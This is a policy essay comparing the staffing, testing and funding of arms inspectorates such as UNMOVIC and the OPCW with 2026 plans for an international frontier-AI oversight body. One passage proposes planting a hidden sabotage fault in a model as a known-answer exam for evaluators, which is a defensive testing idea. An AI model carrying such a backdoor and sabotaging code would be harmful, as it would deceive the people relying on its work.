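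Critics thought the new rules had weakened the inspectors. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the Council now put more emphasis on supervising the chairman than on controlling Iraq. It also reported that some Council members were pressing Blix not to use experienced arms control experts. If so, governments were still trying to exclude some inspectors despite a rule meant to keep them from choosing inspectors.

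The change from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC did lose experienced staff, but the hiring rules were only partly to blame. By April 2000, 16 months after the inspections stopped, about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. The rest could apply for UN jobs but had to compete with everyone else. UNMOVIC's roster provided plenty of inspectors but not enough people to lead them, because only headquarters staff could be chief inspectors, and in early 2003 headquarters had 75 professional staff. The experienced ones were also needed in New York to write reports for the Council, and the two divisions competed for them.

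Another concern was that governments would share less intelligence with a body they did not staff. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001), Hatt, a British defence official and former UNSCOM commissioner, writes that intelligence agencies always share reluctantly with international organisations. Hatt still recommended that such organisations pay their own intelligence analysts, so that the analysts know whom they work for, and assume that the analysts will stay in touch with their old agencies. By February 2003, about a dozen countries had given UNMOVIC information, and it used much of this to plan inspections. UNSCOM may have received more, but there is no published count.

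After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group, headed by Duelfer from early 2004, concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. UNSCOM's borrowed experts and Iraq's own secret destruction of weapons in 1991 had therefore largely eliminated them. UNMOVIC's failure to find stockpiles was not a sign of incompetence, but it does not prove that its inspectors were as good as UNSCOM's either, because even the best team would have found none.

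Missiles are a slightly better test, since Iraq had started to build banned ones while the inspectors were away. UNMOVIC had to decide whether the Al Samoud 2 broke the 150-kilometre limit, but did not have to discover it, because Iraq had declared it. UNMOVIC's staff assessed the missile, consulted experts from six countries, including the United States and China, and ordered Iraq to destroy it. This was competent work, but it is weak evidence of how they would have done against a well-hidden programme.

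The findings also weaken the complaint about intelligence. Governments had sent UNMOVIC reports of underground facilities and mobile laboratories, and inspectors spent scarce time on them. The Survey Group found no weapons laboratories of this kind. More tips like these would have helped little, and inspectors independent of the governments that supplied them were well placed to report that they had turned up nothing. Even if the new staffing rules made inspectors more independent, they could not ensure that powerful members would believe them, and Washington and London went to war anyway.

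UNMOVIC continued to train people and analyse its records after the war, using what remained of the oil money to fund this work. In its final report, the commission described a roster of 350 experts from more than 50 countries and asked the UN to find a way to preserve their skills, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The Council closed the commission in June 2007 without creating a successor.

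## The chemical weapons inspectorate: fixed terms and tested laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague was already a permanent inspectorate when the Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007. Since 1997 it has checked that its members destroy their chemical weapons and that their chemical industries do not make new ones. Its staff carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

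Nearly all of the OPCW's professional staff have to leave after seven years, however good they are. The outside laboratories that analyse its samples can keep that role for decades, as long as they continue to pass its tests.

### The seven-year limit

In 1999, the OPCW's members decided that it should be a "non-career organisation". Its staff regulations (OPCW, 2018) don't allow permanent contracts. A first contract normally lasts no more than three years, extensions become harder to get over time, and service ends after seven years. The Director-General can exempt linguists and locally hired support staff. The Director-General can serve at most two four-year terms, according to the treaty text on Acts Online.

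The seven-year limit keeps the inspectorate from becoming a permanent bureaucracy and regularly frees posts for people from other countries. The OPCW (2003) set a target for one-seventh of the staff covered by the rule to leave each year. If start dates are evenly spread, half of these staff have served for less than three and a half years.

The tenure limit's effect on the distribution of posts among countries is harder to see. The OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010) counted 326 professional staff from 76 countries, a third of them from India, the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Russia. Africans held 11 per cent of the posts and Latin Americans 6 per cent. The OPCW noted that the limit creates vacancies but does not change the criteria for filling them, so one British inspector can replace another. In November 2023 the members adopted an action plan on geographical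 representation, which suggests that they were still dissatisfied with the distribution after 20 years of enforced turnover.

Thirty-five inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, reached the seven-year limit in 2023, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). This was almost certainly far more than the target of one in seven a year, because losing 35 at that rate would require an inspectorate of 245, and the size of the OPCW's whole professional staff suggests it has fewer inspectors than that. One likely reason is that an earlier exception to the limit ran out in 2016. If the OPCW hired many replacements that year, they would all have reached the limit in 2023. The junior inspectors who remained had gained less experience than usual because of the pandemic.

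The inspectors' workload is growing. The members approved 210 industrial inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW (2025). Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 inspectors attended training courses for a total of 984 days, or about 19 days each. All inspectors need some training, but replacing them every seven years increases the amount needed. According to the OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025), managers also paused an upgrade of the software for analysing verification data because they were short of staff. In 2026 the OPCW advertised the post of head of verification a second time to attract more candidates, according to its *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*. The job paid about $16,000 a month, so the time limit, rather than the pay, may have put some people off. The head of IRENA, the intergovernmental agency for renewable energy, has warned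 that its own limits on service make it very vulnerable to losing knowledge and people.

Fixed terms can also weaken inspectors' independence. The staff regulations contain the usual ban on taking instructions from governments, but an inspector in the sixth year of service is looking for another job, and the most likely employers are the inspector's home government or a chemical company.

### Two decades of exceptions

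The members have allowed exceptions almost since they began to enforce the limit.

| Decided | Exception | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | managers could keep staff beyond seven years | until January 2009 |
| 2006 | the same | until April 2012 |
| 2011 | the same, for work on weapons destruction | until 2016, ten years' service at most |
| 2014 | former inspectors could return | no more than 20 per cent of inspectors |
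| 2023 | one-year extensions, up to three per person | 10 posts |
| 2025 | former staff could return for another seven years | 20 posts |

The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) called the second of these a "one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". The OPCW (2011) used the same words when it extended the measure again.

The OPCW may rehire a former inspector for up to three years, but only after a break in service and only if it can find no other qualified candidate, including by promotion. One advertisement for such a job, *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, offers a two-year contract. The OPCW's members renewed the rehiring scheme in 2024 and planned to review it in 2026.

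Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023), in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*, explain why other staff had to wait longer. The two ambassadors, from New Zealand and Panama, led five meetings on the tenure limit in autumn 2023. Most governments supported modest changes, and they agreed on the extensions, which the OPCW (2023) adopted that month. Some governments refused to let former staff return, because people from well-represented countries would be the first to do so. Sixteen months later the OPCW (2025) agreed to let former staff return, with a cap of 20 posts, a normal break of three years and a review in 2027.

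The objection was reasonable, since the pool of former staff reflects past hiring. But the members have reopened the question so often that seven years looks too short for the people who lead inspections. Extending a good team leader's contract is also simpler than waiting three years and hoping they return.

### How a laboratory earns its place

The OPCW has its own laboratory, but it sends samples from investigations to outside "designated laboratories". The OPCW (2023) listed 26 of them in 21 countries for environmental samples such as soil and water, one of them under suspension. Many are government laboratories that also work on their own country's chemical defence. Laboratories qualify through a proficiency test, which the OPCW usually runs twice a year.

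Before each test, the OPCW invites laboratories to take part. The OPCW (2025) also asked entrants for the 58th test to arrange customs clearance so that the samples would not get stuck at a border. Two experienced laboratories usually help, one by preparing the samples and the other by marking the results. In the 51st test, the OPCW (2022) gave these jobs to an Australian and a Spanish laboratory, and 16 laboratories from 14 countries entered, including those two. A laboratory that marks a test can earn an A for it. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States got three of its As this way, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

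Each laboratory then receives several pairs of containers. In each pair, one container holds a sample to which the organisers have added chemicals relevant to the treaty, such as a nerve agent or one of its breakdown products, and the other holds a blank. In the format described in *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a Livermore study, labels tell the laboratory which is which. In this respect the test is easier than a real investigation, where the laboratory receives a sample, a control and a blank in three unmarked containers. Livermore tried the harder version to see how it would report the results.

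Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing*, laboratories receive a scenario when the samples arrive, as they would in a real case. They have two weeks to find every relevant chemical, according to Swissinfo. They do not have to measure the amounts, but the range of possible substances is practically endless. They separate possible targets from harmless background chemicals and put a blank through the same process to check that their equipment has not contaminated the result.

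The marking laboratory grades each report with a letter. In October 2018, 19 of the 22 entrants got an A, two got a B and one got a C. The OPCW discusses provisional results with the laboratories before it publishes the final ones. For the 58th test, which began in October 2025, it planned the discussion for February, and the OPCW (2026) published the results in March. After the third test, the OPCW (1998) rewrote its marking instructions on the evaluators' advice.

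To be designated, a laboratory must have entered at least three of the last five tests and done well in its latest three, according to the OPCW (2024). Three As, or two As and a B, count as doing well. Atas, in a presentation on the system, says a laboratory can miss only one chemical in three consecutive tests, so a B seems to mean one missed chemical. There are two tests a year, each lasting five months, so a newcomer needs about a year and a half to qualify. A laboratory must also hold a recognised quality accreditation.

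Designated laboratories normally have to take at least one test every calendar year. The table follows an imaginary laboratory that enters every test and starts with two As.

| Test | Grade | Latest three grades | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A, A, A | yes |
| 4 | B | A, A, B | yes |
| 5 | A | A, B, A | yes |
| 6 | B | B, A, B | no |
| 7 | A | A, B, A | yes |

After the sixth test the OPCW could suspend the laboratory or withdraw its designation. In either case the OPCW would stop sending it real samples but could still give it other work. One more A would fix this record. If the sixth grade had been a C, the laboratory would need three more good results, over about 18 months, to clear the C from its latest three grades.

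The rules for blood, urine and other biomedical samples are simpler and stricter. A laboratory earns the status by passing two annual tests in a row and loses it if it fails any later test, according to Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*. In 2026 the OPCW was still developing a test for poisons of biological origin, such as ricin. It had by then run seven exercises and two trial tests over about ten years (OPCW, 2026).

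### Several laboratories for one sample

The treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse each sample that inspectors send away. The OPCW gives the samples new codes before distributing them, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material.

The best-known example is the attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, and the government asked the OPCW to check. OPCW experts collected their own samples, and the designated laboratories confirmed the British result. Russia's foreign minister then said that the Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found BZ, a different chemical agent. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ in the control sample to check the quality of the analysis.

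If a single laboratory had done the work without a control, outsiders would have had to decide which of two governments to believe. The procedure settled the chemical question, but Russia still did not accept the conclusion. The OPCW received another Russian note about Salisbury in February 2026.

The OPCW now relies on the same laboratories for its work in Syria, where it is looking for what remains of the former government's chemical weapons. A sample from August 2025 contained traces of a chemical warfare agent at one undeclared site. Inspectors returned in January 2026, took four more samples and planned to send them to designated laboratories as well. More than 100 sites may need a visit, and inspectors had reached 20 by March 2026.

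### Steady dues and occasional gifts

Compulsory dues provide €80.0 million of the €82.9 million that members approved for 2026. They are reliable over a year but less so from month to month. In late 2025, about one in six members (32) were in arrears. Late payments that year forced the OPCW to take €3.0 million from its reserve, and it narrowly avoided doing so again in November. Members want the reserve to hold €8–9 million, enough to replace five or six weeks of dues.

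In November 2025 the members divided up €3.4 million left over from 2023, probably mostly dues that had arrived too late to spend that year. About half went to cybersecurity and protecting the building, which demonstrators had forced their way into in 2021, and €0.4 million went to a new fund for Syria.

Inflation has done more lasting damage to the OPCW's finances than members' late payments. The budget lost purchasing power for over a decade, until members agreed to a large increase for 2024–2025. Managers had warned them, with the external auditor's support, that the budget freeze was unsustainable. The IAEA's members faced the same choice two years later and froze its budget.

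Voluntary contributions pay for most of the work in Syria, although the Director-General calls it the OPCW's most complex and resource-intensive task. The members seem uneasy about this arrangement, since they agreed to review it in 2026. Another fund, for protecting Ukraine against chemical attack, had received €8.2 million by March 2026 and spent €3.4 million. The rest is earmarked, so the OPCW could not use it for Syria or to cover late dues. CBW Events' catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists a November 2026 announcement of more than €800,000 from Denmark.

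The most successful appeal was for the Centre for Chemistry and Technology, a laboratory and training site near The Hague. More than 50 countries and the EU pledged about €34 million for it, and it opened in May 2023, according to the OPCW's *Contribution to the Report of the Secretary-General*. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it hosted 13 of the 30 training courses for inspection staff. Voluntary money suits a building, which donors pay for once and can see, better than the salaries of the scientists who work there, which must be paid every year.

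### What AI evaluators could copy

Of the OPCW's practices, the entrance exam for laboratories would be the easiest for an AI oversight body to copy. The European Commission chose its evaluation contractors from written bids, and the first joint test by national AI institutes produced three different scores for one model. An exam could reveal such differences before anyone had to rely on a result. The body could train a hidden fault into a downloadable model, such as a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of code, and send each candidate both the altered model and an unaltered copy. The body would know the right answer, as the OPCW knows what is in its samples. In real cases, it could give the same model to two evaluators who could not consult each other, and add an altered model as a control.

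An exam of this kind would cover only part of the work. Evaluators also have to find out how much a model can do at its best. Nobody knows the correct answer to that, so the body could only compare evaluators' scores with one another.

Chemistry also changes far more slowly than AI. A nerve agent leaves the same chemical traces every year, so the OPCW has been able to refine its methods over 58 tests. An AI body would need new exam models with new kinds of hidden faults as the technology advanced. At the OPCW's pace of five months per test, leading companies might release new models before the results were out. AI's rapid change would make a seven-year limit on staff somewhat less harmful, since much of an evaluator's technical knowledge goes out of date sooner than that.

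Secrecy is a bigger difference between chemical and AI testing. A laboratory that studies old OPCW samples gets better at finding chemical weapons, which is what the OPCW wants. AI tests have to stay private because developers could train their models on them. Each extra evaluator makes a leak more likely, which is a reason not to give the same test to several evaluators, even though sending samples to more than one laboratory worked well for the OPCW in the Salisbury case.

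An AI body would also find it harder to suspend a contractor. Governments need chemical laboratories for their own defence, so a suspended laboratory can usually carry on with its other work. A small evaluation company might lose a large part of its income and challenge the decision in court. Losing one of 26 laboratories also matters less to the OPCW than losing one of a handful of contractors would to an AI body. National AI institutes would suit this system better than private contractors, because their governments already pay for them and a failed test would not put them out of business.

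## Plans for an international body for frontier AI

The older inspectorates began with a treaty or a Security Council resolution that settled, at least roughly, who would hire the staff and who would pay them. Most of the plans that governments announced in 2026 for frontier models, the most advanced AI models, have not reached that stage.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, launched their call for international action on AI on 21 September 2026. The one-page text published by the Finnish presidency asks companies to test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states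 together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The call contains nothing about staff, dues or secondment. The call's request that governments ensure countries in all regions have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation" would be expensive to meet, but it does not specify who would pay. The size of the institution also depends on what "enable" means. A body that carried out verification itself might need hundreds of inspectors, while one that approved the work of national institutes might need only a few dozen people. The Turkish broadcaster A News reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, which suggests the larger version.

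The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Singapore and Kenya. The Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Five of the ten members of the network of AI institutes support the call, but the British institute, the largest, does not, so the signatories have few evaluators to offer.

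António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call, and Henna Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, according to Uuk. But the call is not binding, and governments have yet to negotiate the thresholds, the testing rules or the institution.

### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 people on 9 November, some by video link, and the meeting ended with a "Paris call" for AI safety and security. Six governments signed it, according to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. BetaKit reported that ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, but not Google or Meta. Other reports said seven companies attended the meeting, so some of the ten must have signed without attending.

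Several governments not on BetaKit's list also took part. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) names the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary among the participants. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to the news site Libnanews (2026).

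The Paris call goes further than the Finnish-Norwegian one because it identifies people who could do the work. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models, building on the work of the existing network of institutes. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, collect them in a public repository, and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. They will only study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The French presidency gave no timetable and set no penalties for companies that break their promises.

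These are continuing tasks, and the network apparently has no employees for them. Someone has to check each result before it goes into the repository, chase late submissions, and decide whether a detail would help an attacker. Even a team of four would cost €500,000 a year at the €125,000 per evaluator assumed earlier. A member institute could pay for this, but the repository would then depend on that institute's next budget. An early-warning service would need more people because it has to run at night and at weekends.

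### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public benefits from the technology. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

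The third aim would need evaluators, and for now Burnham is offering Britain's. He said he was opening up the "capabilities and expertise" of the AI Security Institute to other countries, and he has offered its help to companies that want their models evaluated independently. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Relying on the British institute is the quickest way to give many countries access to good evaluators, because it already has the staff, the computing power and working relationships with the main developers. But those countries would then depend on British ministers. They would have no vote on the institute's budget or priorities, and no say in which models it tested first. Britain could offer this help throughout its presidency and then withdraw it in 2028.

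The G20 is also not well suited to a permanent task. It has no staff of its own, and the country organising its work changes with each presidency. Its leaders act by consensus, so the United States or China could block the Compact or weaken its wording. Having both countries as members is also an advantage, because a text they accepted would cover the home governments of most leading AI companies.

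Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. The AI Security Institute had just written to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

### What the United States and China want

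The United States objects to an international regulator in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said each country should make its own laws. The administration prefers partnerships among free-market economies, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported in June from a summit in Washington. President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

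The United States may also discourage other countries from joining. 24 часа's *Китай се противопоставя на блоковата конфронтация в областта на изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian newspaper article, refers to reports that the administration planned to write to countries that had signed its declaration on AI opportunities, asking them not to join other mechanisms that conflict with American initiatives. It is unclear which mechanisms the administration meant, but a government that depends on American chips would probably hesitate to pay dues to any of them.

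China says it supports international governance, provided it goes through the UN. A foreign ministry spokesman called the UN the "main channel", according to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. China is "not opposed to international oversight" within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). These statements do not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and it has signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian call nor the Paris one.

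Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a regular US-China dialogue on AI, with the first talks planned for November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The dialogue would include a channel for reporting incidents and might produce protocols for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control. Diplomats can run such a channel without a new organisation, but neither side could use it to check what the other reported.

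### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders. Kazakhstan's president also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, so governments can evidently support both.

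Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its aims do not include inspecting or testing models, so it may never become an oversight body. Xinhua does not report when the agreement takes effect, how many people the organisation will employ or, beyond a general commitment to "joint contribution", how members will share the cost.

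If the members use a scale based on national income, China will pay most of the budget, because its economy is larger than all the others' combined. The IAEA charges its largest payer 25 per cent. A similar cap for the Shanghai organisation would leave 28 countries with much smaller economies to pay the other 75 per cent. They are unlikely to accept that for a large organisation. China will therefore probably be both host and main funder, as Britain is for the International AI Safety Report, and the organisation's independence will depend on how much control over hiring and spending China gives up.

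The day after the signing, President Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The offer came from China, not the new organisation, but it could attract members who care more about access to training than oversight. The European and British plans offer them little that is as definite.

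| Plan | Status in early December 2026 | United States and China | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | open for signature, not binding | neither has signed | an institution that UN members may create |
| Paris call | open for signature, no penalties | neither has signed | the existing network of AI institutes |
| Manchester Compact | planned for November 2027 | both belong to the G20 | at first, Britain's AI Security Institute |
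| World AI Cooperation Organization | founding agreement signed | China leads it; the United States has not joined | a new organisation in Shanghai |

### What researchers' designs imply about staff

Researchers have described what an international body would do in more detail than governments have, and its tasks largely determine whom it has to hire. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the race towards AI smarter than people, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, ban research that leads towards AI smarter than people, and track advanced AI chips. An organisation called the Coalition Technical Body would carry out the agreement.

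Much of this work, such as counting chips and checking how a data centre uses them, does not require people who can evaluate a model. It is closer to what the IAEA does with uranium, and the body could recruit for it from chipmakers, cloud companies and customs services. Finding staff to enforce the ban on research would be harder, because inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden experiment in someone else's code, and AI companies compete for the people who can do that.

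A body that depended on two rivals would also need some independence from both. Under late Cold War arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own inspectors to the other's bases. These inspectors were not expected to be neutral, because each side's suspicion gave the other a reason to comply. American and Chinese inspectors could work the same way, but smaller members would then have to trust findings that neither rival had an interest in explaining to them. Mixed teams of international employees would serve those members better, though both rivals would probably want the right to refuse individual inspectors, as governments can with the IAEA.

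In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues compare ten ways to detect violations. Some, such as satellite images, energy data and financial intelligence, do not require the other country's help. Others require visits to data centres and chip factories, or features built into the chips. A body that relies more on the first group needs fewer inspectors but depends more on what national intelligence agencies choose to share, which caused trouble in Iraq.

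*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a body with a much lighter task, certifying countries instead of companies. It would check that each national regulator enforces common standards, and members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries. If six auditors spent two months on each country, 20 full-time people could examine 20 countries a year. But every national regulator would still need its own evaluators, so this design moves the shortage of specialists to the member states without reducing it.

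### An invented budget

None of the governments' plans includes a budget, so this example is invented. The countries are plausible members, but none has agreed to anything like it. The body has 200 technical staff and employs 150 of them itself. Each employee costs €200,000 a year, including pension and office. This is more than the €125,000 assumed earlier because the body has to compete with salaries in London. Governments lend the other 50 and keep paying them, so the body spends only €60,000 on each, for allowances and equipment. Computing power, security and buildings cost €17 million.

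The body's funding totals €50 million a year. Members pay €40 million in dues based loosely on national income, and the other €10 million comes from two-year voluntary pledges. Japan is the largest payer because the United States and China do not join.

| Member | Share (%) | Dues (€ million) | Dues if Japan leaves and the others cover its share (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 8.0 | 0 |
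| Germany | 16 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| France | 11 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Canada | 7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| South Korea | 7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Australia | 6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Spain | 6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| About 20 smaller members | 16 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Total | 100 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

If Japan leaves and the others agree to cover its share, each pays a quarter more. Germany's bill rises by €1.6 million, and its finance ministry may wonder whether Germany should leave too. If the others refuse, the body loses €8 million a year. It can't quickly cut spending on computing and buildings, so it has to dismiss 40 employees.

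If the 50 lent staff are recalled, the body loses no income and saves €3 million in allowances, enough to pay for 15 new employees. That would leave it 35 people short, and replacing all 50 would cost another €7 million a year. If the pledges lapse after two years, the body loses €10 million and has to dismiss 50 employees.

| What happens | Income (€ million) | Employees | Lent staff | All technical staff |
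|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Japan leaves | 42 | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Governments recall their staff | 50 | 165 | 0 | 165 |
| Pledges lapse | 40 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| All three together | 32 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The scenario in the last row is more plausible than it looks. A large member that loses interest in the body is likely to stop paying dues, honoring pledges and lending staff at about the same time, and other governments may follow.

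A reserve would delay the effects of these losses. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed that the agency hold a reserve of one month's budget. For this body, that would be about €4.2 million, enough to cover Japan's missing dues for six months. A reserve of €10 million would cover them for 15 months, and members could build it up in five years by paying an extra 5 per cent on their dues. If all three losses happened at once, keeping the 150 employees would cost €15 million a year more than the body received, and the larger reserve would last eight months. That is long enough for members to meet and decide what to do, but hardly long enough to replace 50 specialists, since recruitment at the AI Office has often taken longer.

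Longer commitments would reduce the losses themselves. If members had to give two years' notice and keep paying until it expired, Japan's €8 million would continue for two years. The others could take over its share gradually, with Germany paying €7.2 million in the first year and €8.0 million in the second, and the body might not have to dismiss anyone. Pledges could also run for five years and end at different times. If five donors gave €2 million each and one pledge ended every year, the body would have to replace €2 million at a time, enough for 10 employees, instead of the funding for all 50 at once. Governments could stagger the return of lent staff in the same way.

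The invented body would need the reserve even if every member had signed a long commitment, because members might still not pay. Arrears on the scale of the IAEA's in May 2026, about 28 per cent of a year's budget, would leave the body €11.2 million short, more than it would lose if Japan left.

### The case against a new body

Cost is the weakest objection to the hypothetical body, which would spend less than a third of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification. Germany would pay it about a quarter of what it pays the IAEA. Testing might need far more computing power than the budgeted €17 million would buy, but the members could easily afford to double that amount.

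Finding the 200 people would be harder. The British institute had about 90 technical staff in 2025 and the AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, so the new body would need more specialists than both together. Many would have to come from those two institutions, which would set back the only public bodies in Europe that now test frontier models. Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national institutes, and the Paris signatories also chose to build on the network. Both approaches would leave evaluators in their current jobs.

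Supporters can reply that a shared body needs fewer experts than separate national ones, as the European Commission estimated for the AI Office's new supervision tasks. Most UN members will never have an institute like London's, so their choice is between a shared body and relying on another country's findings. The body would also do less damage if it grew by 30 or 40 people a year, trained some of its recruits itself, and borrowed others temporarily. But it would then take five years or more to reach full size, which may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

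AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, also worries mainly about time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks governments have lost control of the companies rather than of the technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

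Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate a new international agreement, although the same few officials may have to do both. But existing laws have gaps, such as the EU AI Act's general exemption for testing before release. An unfunded international body would also give governments a convenient excuse not to fund national regulators. Setting up an international body does not have to take years. The UN had inspectors in Iraq within two months because the Security Council agreed on the task and governments lent the staff.

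There is no such agreement on AI. Without the United States and China, a new body would have no right to enter most of the companies that build frontier models, and it might spend its money testing models from countries that were already cooperative. Its supporters have two partial answers. The AI Office can already demand documents from American companies that sell models in the EU, whether or not Washington supports global governance. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris call, although the US government did not, and both have let outside evaluators work inside the company. However, companies can end voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient, and Google and Meta have not promised even voluntary access.

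The choice of host would affect which of the two powers might join later. A body under the UN would meet China's stated condition, and the General Assembly could create it over American objections, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. If the UN's regular budget paid for it, the United States would owe more than a fifth of the cost and could withhold the money. Separate dues, paid only by members, would avoid that problem, and the United States could still join if a later government wanted to.
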